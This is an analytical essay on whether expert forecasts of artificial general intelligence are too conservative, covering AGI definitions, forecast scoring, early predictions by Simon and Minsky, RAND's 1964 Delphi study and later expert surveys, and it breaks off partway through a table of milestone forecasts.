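# Whether Expert Forecasts of AGI Are Too Conservative: Fast and Cautious Timelines Against the Record

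## What AGI forecasts predict and how one could be too conservative

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. Computer scientists, survey researchers, professional forecasters and policy institutes have tried since the 1950s to estimate when it will arrive. These estimates, called timelines, usually give a probability for each year. People quote the median date, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

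As of late 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive are decades apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members expect AI to take over AI research during 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, that spring, the median forecast was 2050 among experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and 2047 among the panel's superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on mostly geopolitical and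 economic questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast of 2047 from AI researchers asked one version of the question and 2116 from those asked another.

Part of that spread arises because the forecasters are not all dating the same event. The rest is real disagreement, much of it about whether the experts and institutions that give later dates are too conservative, meaning that they expect progress to come later or be smaller than it turns out to be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that nearly every group made this mistake over the eighteen months to October 2026. Experts in the field's early decades made the opposite mistake. We can't tell from either record whether today's AGI dates are too late, because nobody can check an AGI date directly until AGI exists.

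### What has to happen for a date to count

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the policy research organization RAND and found eight kinds of definition in use. These are the targets behind the best-known dates, along with RAND's own working definition:

| Target | What has to be true | Source |
|---|---|---|
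| AGI (RAND) | Systems match or outdo people at most work that has economic value, in many different fields | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI (LEAP) | A system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor | Forecasting Research Institute |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
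| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues |

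HLMI covers physical tasks, which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out. Metaculus's four-part definition includes robotic skills. 80,000 Hours considers that requirement too strict because robotics lags behind, but considers the definition too lax in other ways because it has no condition about long projects or new scientific insight. A system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues also give an older definition of HLMI, under which machines need only match a typical person in most professions. That is a far lower bar than the other HLMI definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

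The oddest gap is between HLMI and full automation of labor. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers put the second milestone almost seventy years after the first. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which contradicts this explanation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. Respondents may have ignored the instruction. They may also have been influenced by the questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs that came before the occupation question, or by the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which only the HLMI question included. AI Impacts' *How should we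 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests pooling the answers to the two questions and publishing the full range of responses. Until someone finds the cause of the gap, neither median is a reliable measure of what AI researchers believe.

Definitions also limit what a piece of evidence can prove. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research, but points out that people with long timelines mostly doubt the later step from SAR to TED-AI, which they think may have to wait for data from fields outside AI research. A forecaster could therefore be years too late on SAR and still be right about TED-AI. Some forecasts give no definition to check against. The last prediction in the 2026 State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is just "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone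 could grade it a year later without one.

### Existence, deployment and economic change

Two forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when firms put it into widely used products and workflows. Measurable effects on productivity, labor markets or national security come later still. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects.

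Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Suppose a company builds a system in 2029 that meets RAND's definition. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. With the same lag, AI's effects would come between 2049 and 2069, and both forecasters would be right. With a five-year lag, the effects would come in 2034, and the economist would be wrong. Whether the two predictions conflict therefore depends on the speed of diffusion, the spread of a capability through firms and the economy. The lag could be short because software needs no new factories (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help deploy itself.

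Whether a forecast was too conservative has to be judged on different evidence depending on whether it predicted AI's capabilities or its economic effects. A startling model in a laboratory does not refute an economist's forecast of effects, just as a calm job market in 2031 would not refute a researcher's forecast of capabilities. Some LEAP questions separate the two by asking what effects experts expect given a particular speed of AI progress, so experts can answer without judging which speed is more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

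LEAP's AGI question mixes the stages a little. The system has to be commercially available, and more than half of the panelists have to agree that it is AGI. A model that its developer kept in-house would not count. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss timelines, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of everyone on Earth.

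### What a single date stands for

A forecast date such as 2047 is one point on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which is the median. Quoting only the median omits the 10% chance, in the combined forecast, that HLMI arrives at least two decades sooner.

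The median is also different from the mode, the single most likely year. AGI distributions are usually skewed, because AGI could take a century but cannot arrive in the past. A forecaster might give 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spread the rest over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2031, the year her running total passes 50%. She still gives a 49% chance that AGI comes after 2031.

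Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in what was then their modal year, though their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them and concedes that the group had not reported its old medians very prominently.

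LEAP's 2050 needs a different correction because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between them crosses 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the panel's unconditional median is clearly later than the quoted 2050.

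### How conservatism would show

A forecaster's conservatism can show in the direction of her errors, the probabilities she gave to events that later happened, and how she revises her forecasts.

Direction is the easiest to check, but it requires questions whose answers are now known. If her medians are fair, progress should beat them about half the time. On ten independent questions, progress would beat nine or more of her medians by luck only about 1% of the time. But real questions are seldom independent. One better training method can raise AI scores in coding, mathematics and science together, so ten misses may be closer to one miss counted ten times. Todd's result has this weakness because it all comes from one eighteen-month period. The error also varied by group. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were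 mostly a little too optimistic.

Counting the directions of forecast errors ignores how confident each forecaster was, which scoring rules take into account. Suppose two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, estimate the probability that an AI system will reach a certain score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, by the end of the year. Ruth says 10% and Omar says 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

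| | Ruth (10%) | Omar (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Log score if it happens | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.11 | 0.92 |

Under both rules, Ruth expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. If Ruth had said 1%, her Brier score after the event would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while her log score, which has no maximum, would have doubled to 4.61.

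If the system reaches the score, Omar's and Ruth's log scores differ by 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6, because Omar gave that result six times the probability Ruth did. This is decent evidence for Omar's view of AI but far from proof, since events with a true chance of 10% still happen one time in ten. If Ruth gives 10% to ten unrelated events and six of them happen, she is poorly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities do not match how often the events occur.

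Even a forecaster with very short timelines can fail this way. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If the 1.7 estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92 and a log score above 3.2. The estimate is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

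The subtlest evidence on whether forecasts are too conservative is how forecasters revise them. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction perhaps should have made the whole change at once. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so if she says 40% today and expects to say 50% on average next year, she should say 50% now. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) shows that good forecasts can still tend to move in one direction, because this rule constrains only the average. Many small steps one way can balance a small chance of a large jump the other way, and this is nearly always the pattern for questions of the form "will it happen by this date?"

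A crowd forecast can also drift because it still counts old predictions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a question on which many people have entered 80% when events cut the real chance to about 10%. A few newcomers enter 10% each day, but the old entries stay in the average, so it falls gradually over weeks.

### Why an AGI date can fail in only one direction

Suppose one person predicts AGI by the end of 2025 and another predicts it for 2060. The first forecast fails on January 1, 2026, but nobody can show that the second is too late until AGI arrives, when every later date fails at once. Before then, a list of failed AGI forecasts can contain only dates that were too early, however biased the remaining forecasts may be.

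Published scorecards also favor forecasts of later dates. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions and marked four as missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That prediction did fail, but the same prediction for 2060 could not yet have been marked as missed, so the tally doesn't support the later date. Probabilistic forecasts reduce this asymmetry but don't remove it. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance by then isn't refuted, but she takes a penalty that a forecaster who said 2060 mostly avoids.

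Evidence that forecasts place AGI too late therefore has to come from milestones on the way to AGI or from revisions to the forecasts. Milestones are an imperfect guide. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which people who expected AGI before 2030 were roughly as accurate on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

Revisions to AGI forecasts are more informative than they look, because a sound forecast date should normally move later as years pass without AGI. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance of still having no AGI after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5, so her median date is the middle of 2040. If AGI has not arrived five years later and her yearly chance is still 5%, the median is still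 13.5 years away, which is now the middle of 2045. Her date has moved five years even though she made no mistake and learned nothing except that AGI had not arrived.

Her probabilities always follow the averaging rule. In 2027 she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. There is a 23% chance that it arrives in the first five years, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 77% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 23%. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average 40%. An observer would most likely see her lower the figure year after year, but would be wrong to call her biased for it. The same arithmetic could explain, without any bias, the pattern that Sarma and colleagues call moving horizon bias, in which forecasters place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked.

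Under any distribution, waiting alone can push a median date later or leave it unchanged, but it can never bring the date forward, because each year that passes without AGI shifts probability to the years that remain. The median moves earlier only when news of progress is stronger than the forecaster expected. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Under a constant yearly chance, six years without AGI would have moved it to 2076. Changes in who takes part may explain some of the difference, but a shift of that size means that the evidence greatly surprised the crowd. However, 80,000 Hours found that the date moved later by two years over the year to February 2026. A constant yearly chance accounts for one of those years, and the other suggests that users found progress in 2025 a little slower than they had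 expected.

A forecaster can be surprised repeatedly in the same direction without being biased. If she gives fast progress a 20% chance and progress turns out to be fast, she will keep moving her dates earlier as each month's evidence rules out more of the slower scenarios, and she will have reasoned well throughout. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November 2026, and those revisions alone could be such a case. Such surprises are hard to attribute to luck when forecasters with different methods are surprised in the same direction, on unrelated questions, over several separate periods.

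## Early predictions and RAND's 1964 expert study

The founders of AI were the first to put dates on AGI. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped write some of the earliest AI programs, made the best-known predictions in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He and Allen Newell published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He put no date on that prediction, but he made four narrower ones for the next ten years.

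Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's "Heuristic Problem Solving" (1958) predicted that by 1967 "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. It also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and that one would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

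All four predictions missed the deadline. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 1967, critics did not regard any computer's music that highly. The psychology prediction came closest, because many psychologists started to describe the mind as an information processor, but most of their theories never became programs.

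Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this line to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He points out that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, and therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could do better, if the machine is worth even more in other work. Simon's remarks about jobs are therefore consistent with machines that can do everything, and they qualify his economic forecast but not his technical one. The technical forecast had failed by 1980, or by 1985 if he made it in 1965.

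Marvin Minsky, another founder, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016, before that happened. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which was wrong by any ordinary definition of a generation.

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years to develop, if anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. All three forecasts put the event 16 to 24 years away, though he described it differently each time.

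### How common the optimism was

The most extreme quotation from the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other problems. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said his views at the time were much more cautious, but this is hard to check because the earliest source Muehlhauser found for those views dates from 1981.

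Some prominent scientists were skeptical. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But in the same article he warned that predictions about technology are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and the AI pioneer John McCarthy tried and failed to talk John Pierce of Bell Labs out of his doubts. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics had less reason to write one down.

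The earliest survey he found, from 1972, supports him. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. So nearly three quarters rejected a timetable like Simon's. Still, a majority expected it by 2022, which was too early. The survey came after the field had run into trouble, so it may understate how optimistic researchers had been in the 1960s.

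Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed HLMI as something that might arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other about overpromising. For the twentieth century at least, the common claim that AI experts have repeatedly predicted AGI too early is based mostly on one episode and a few famous men.

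### RAND's 1964 Delphi study

Decades before its AGI reports of 2025 and 2026, RAND tried to get forecasts from a procedure instead of from famous men. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts fill in questionnaires separately and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers before they answer again. Separating the experts was meant to stop the most persuasive or famous of them from swaying the rest.

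Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and 7 more were RAND consultants. They served on six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel responded in each round. The automation forecasts therefore come from roughly fifteen people, although accounts of the study usually mention all 82.

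In the first round, the panelists proposed possible developments. In the second, each panelist estimated the probability that a development would happen in each of several periods, and the researchers calculated the year by which that panelist gave it a 50% chance. They used the median of those years as the panel's date, and the quartiles marked off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. For widespread automatic decision-making in management, the median was 1979 and the quartiles were 1977 and 1997. In the last two rounds, the researchers reported the majority view, asked dissenters for their reasons and shared some of them with the group.

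The quartiles measure how much the panelists disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. To measure uncertainty, Gordon and Helmer asked some panels by what date they were 90% confident an event would have happened. The typical answer was 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date.

The wording of the question strongly affected the panel's most AGI-like forecast. The researchers first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that could understand a standard IQ test, printed in English, and score above 150. The median answer to the new question was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. One round later the median was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000, so the panel looked much more united than it had at the start, though it was now answering an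 easier question.

Gordon and Helmer give numerical medians for five of the automation panel's 25 developments. They list the developments in order of median date, so each of the other 20 medians must fall between two of those five. For these, the table gives a range. Scoring the forecasts takes some judgment because Gordon and Helmer admit that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

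| Development | Panel's median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | Roughly on time: American control centers had computerized radar tracking by the mid-1970s, though it missed some aircraft |
| Stores linked to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Roughly on time: electronic card authorization began in 1973 and store terminals spread in the 1980s |
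| Automated search of legal information | 1974–1979 | On time: the Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automated office work and services displace 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Too early: office employment kept growing |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Some 40 years too early: fluent translation came with neural networks in the mid-2010s |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | Too early: computers advised managers but seldom replaced them |
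| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Too early: even robot vacuum cleaners reached the mass market only after 2002 |
| Machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | At least 30 years too early: nothing came close before the language models of the 2020s |
| Automated highways and self-driving cars | 1990–2010 | Too early: Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area |
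| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | On time in substance: newspapers were on the web by the mid-1990s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Too early: implants let some paralyzed people control a computer but make nobody smarter |

Four of the eleven forecasts were about right and seven were too early. The accurate ones all involve storing, moving or looking up information, while most of the others needed a machine to understand language, exercise judgment or cope with the physical world. The panel was also overconfident. If its forecast for the IQ machine followed the usual 1.8 ratio, it was 90% confident of having one by about 2011.

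The same study's population panel made the opposite error. Its median forecast for the year 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the panel's forecast was much more conservative than a simple extrapolation of past growth.

In RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) says that many of the study's predictions came true, and her examples include language translators. But a dated forecast should be judged by its date, and translators arrived about four decades later than predicted. Bauman is also a little kind to the panels when she attributes the idea of breeding intelligent apes and cetaceans for menial labor to "one expert", since the science panel's median date for it was 2020. She does report that the population forecast was off by about 80 years. The panel expected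 8 billion people by 2100, and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

When the researchers asked a question more than once, the experts' answers converged, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. Ten years later, in another RAND report, *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that such agreement doesn't make forecasts accurate. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method was unreliable and unvalidated, that it produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and that institutions should stop using it until someone had tested it properly. He judged the method rather than the forecasts' accuracy because most of the forecasts hadn't come due.

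### Dreyfus's attack on AI, also from RAND

In August 1964, a month before the Delphi report came out, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND that became one of the most famous attacks on AI. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND had recruited Dreyfus through his brother, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI work led by Newell and Simon. The Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* adds that Paul Armer, who hired him, was surprised by the result and delayed publishing it. RAND eventually published it with a notice that the views were the author's own. The Delphi report carries a similar notice, so neither was RAND's official forecast.

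In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's predictions with the progress of the following eight years. The chess program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. One reviewer had celebrated a computer's "new" geometry proof that actually dated from about 300 AD. Another researcher had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they weren't doing so by 1963. In machine translation, five government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations.

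Dreyfus saw quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought this happened because the programs of the day could not, as people do, take in cues at the edge of their attention, pick out what is essential in a situation, or use context to cope with ambiguity. In his view, the early successes came on problems that needed none of these abilities, so more of the same work would not solve the harder problems.

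Muehlhauser finds this largely correct and impressive in hindsight, and guesses, without being sure, that it would have persuaded him at the time. But Dreyfus also erred in the other direction. He wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program at MIT beat him. More importantly, he claimed that major progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain. According to Wollowski (2024) in *Alchemy and AI*, neural networks outperformed people by 2024 in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving. Those networks run on digital computers. In Dreyfus's defense, Muehlhauser argues that he often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the hand-written rules of the 1960s. On that reading Dreyfus was right about the methods, but he still gave little hint that the same kind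 of machine, programmed differently, would be enough.

### Ninety-five predictions

Anecdotes about Simon and Minsky can't show whether experts in general were biased. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for a general bias in a database of 257 predictions, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the 50% date if given and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If a prediction was only about superintelligence or partial AI, he used its date unchanged.

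Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had done no better than anyone else. This did not surprise them, because people develop good judgment when they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get almost none. They also found that the data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

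Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one option, not whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including Good, appeared in both groups, and the *Life* journalist Darrach counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

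Armstrong then sorted the data by profession. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. Another 23% of the other AI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The clustering therefore remains after the correction, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse.

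A bigger problem is that the sample relies heavily on three groups. Muehlhauser found that they supplied 46 of the 65 predictions in an edited version: 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Five predictions are very little evidence of what experts believed before 1971.

Clustering doesn't prove bias either, because if the chance of AGI is the same every year, the median date stays the same number of years away. AI Impacts treats the similarity between older and newer predictions as only weak evidence that forecasters ignored what they had learned in between.

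### Why the early forecasts were wrong

Every early AGI date that has come due was too early. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because only dates that are too early can be proven wrong before AGI exists, and these all failed for the same reason, that AGI hadn't arrived. Suppose that in 1957 Simon had privately given AGI a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median in 1977. He would have given a 9% chance to there being no AGI by 2026. That outcome counts against his forecast, but reasonable forecasters fairly often see outcomes they thought were that unlikely.

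The narrower predictions are better evidence of optimism because forecasters were wrong in the same direction about different problems (chess, theorems, translation and IQ tests), often by 30 years or more. But even these errors share a cause, which is that the forecasters had seen hand-written programs solve simple problems and assumed the same approach would solve harder ones. A forecaster today who expects a system that solves easy tasks to go on to solve hard ones could be repeating the mistake. Extrapolating from many years of measured progress on hard tasks is a different method, and Simon didn't have the data to use it.

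The founders also had very little idea how much computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

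## Expert surveys and brain-based compute models, 2012 to 2020

Predictions that AGI would arrive around the middle of this century come mostly from surveys of AI researchers and from models that compare computers with the brain. Survey answers depend heavily on who takes part. In 2006, organizers of a conference marking fifty years of AI asked the audience how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never. Five years later, 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI.

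The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe both polls and a larger one of their own. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when HLMI would exist, using the older definition, which asks only for typical human performance in most professions. Respondents named the years by which they gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming that science continued without major disruption. These are the median answers:

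| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
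| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median was 2040 largely because of the AGI conference participants, who supplied 42% of the responses. The medians of the other three groups were all within two years of 2050. The mean was far later, at 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers, which 4% of respondents gave for the 50% date and 16.5% gave for the 90% date.

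They also asked which kinds of research would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). The last three drove most of the progress of the following decade. Many of these experts therefore gave a date without expecting the route that AI then took.

### How the 2016 survey produced its dates

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a more clearly defined population. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. Respondents resembled a sample of non-respondents in seniority and country of origin but had fewer citations on average. The survey used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task.

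The researchers asked the question in two ways. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, as in the later survey that gave 2047. A gamma curve starts at zero and always climbs toward 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come.

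The researchers then averaged the curves year by year. The average reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, which gives the often-quoted median of 2061. This differs from the typical respondent's date. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 1%. The middle respondent's median is 2050, but the average probability for that year is 47%, so the combined median is later.

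The effect was large for the question about full automation of labor. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within 50 years and a 50% chance within 100. The averaged curve reached 10% earlier, at 20 years, and 50% later, at 122 years.

The two ways of asking produced different curves, although they should have produced the same one. After adjustment for region, seniority and other traits, people who named years gave medians about 29% sooner than people who gave probabilities. At that ratio, a forecast of 45 years would shorten to 32. The survey team found no clear reason in forecasting research to prefer either version, so they averaged the two.

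Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much bigger difference, moving the median from 2061 to 2138. The answers conflict even for a single job. North American respondents expected HLMI in 74 years but expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 124, although HLMI includes AI research. They expected automated truck driving in only 11 years, so asking about occupations didn't make them cautious about every job.

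Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median of 30 years for HLMI, and those with degrees from North America gave 74. Citations and seniority had almost no relationship to the forecasts. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, asked a nearly identical question in 2017 and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The agreement between the surveys shows that the result can be reproduced, but it could come from a shared guess as easily as from a well-founded estimate.

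### How the milestone forecasts came out

The most useful part of the 2016 survey is its forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, because many of them can now be checked against what happened. At least 24 people answered each question.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, checked the experts' forecasts and concluded that they had got the pace of progress "just right". He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Only one milestone, beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range.

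Alexander used the answers of people who were asked to name a year. The survey team's published dates combine both ways of asking, and for several milestones they are quite different:

| Milestone | Date Alexander used | Published date | Reached, in Alexander's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | Not by June 2023 |
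| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 |
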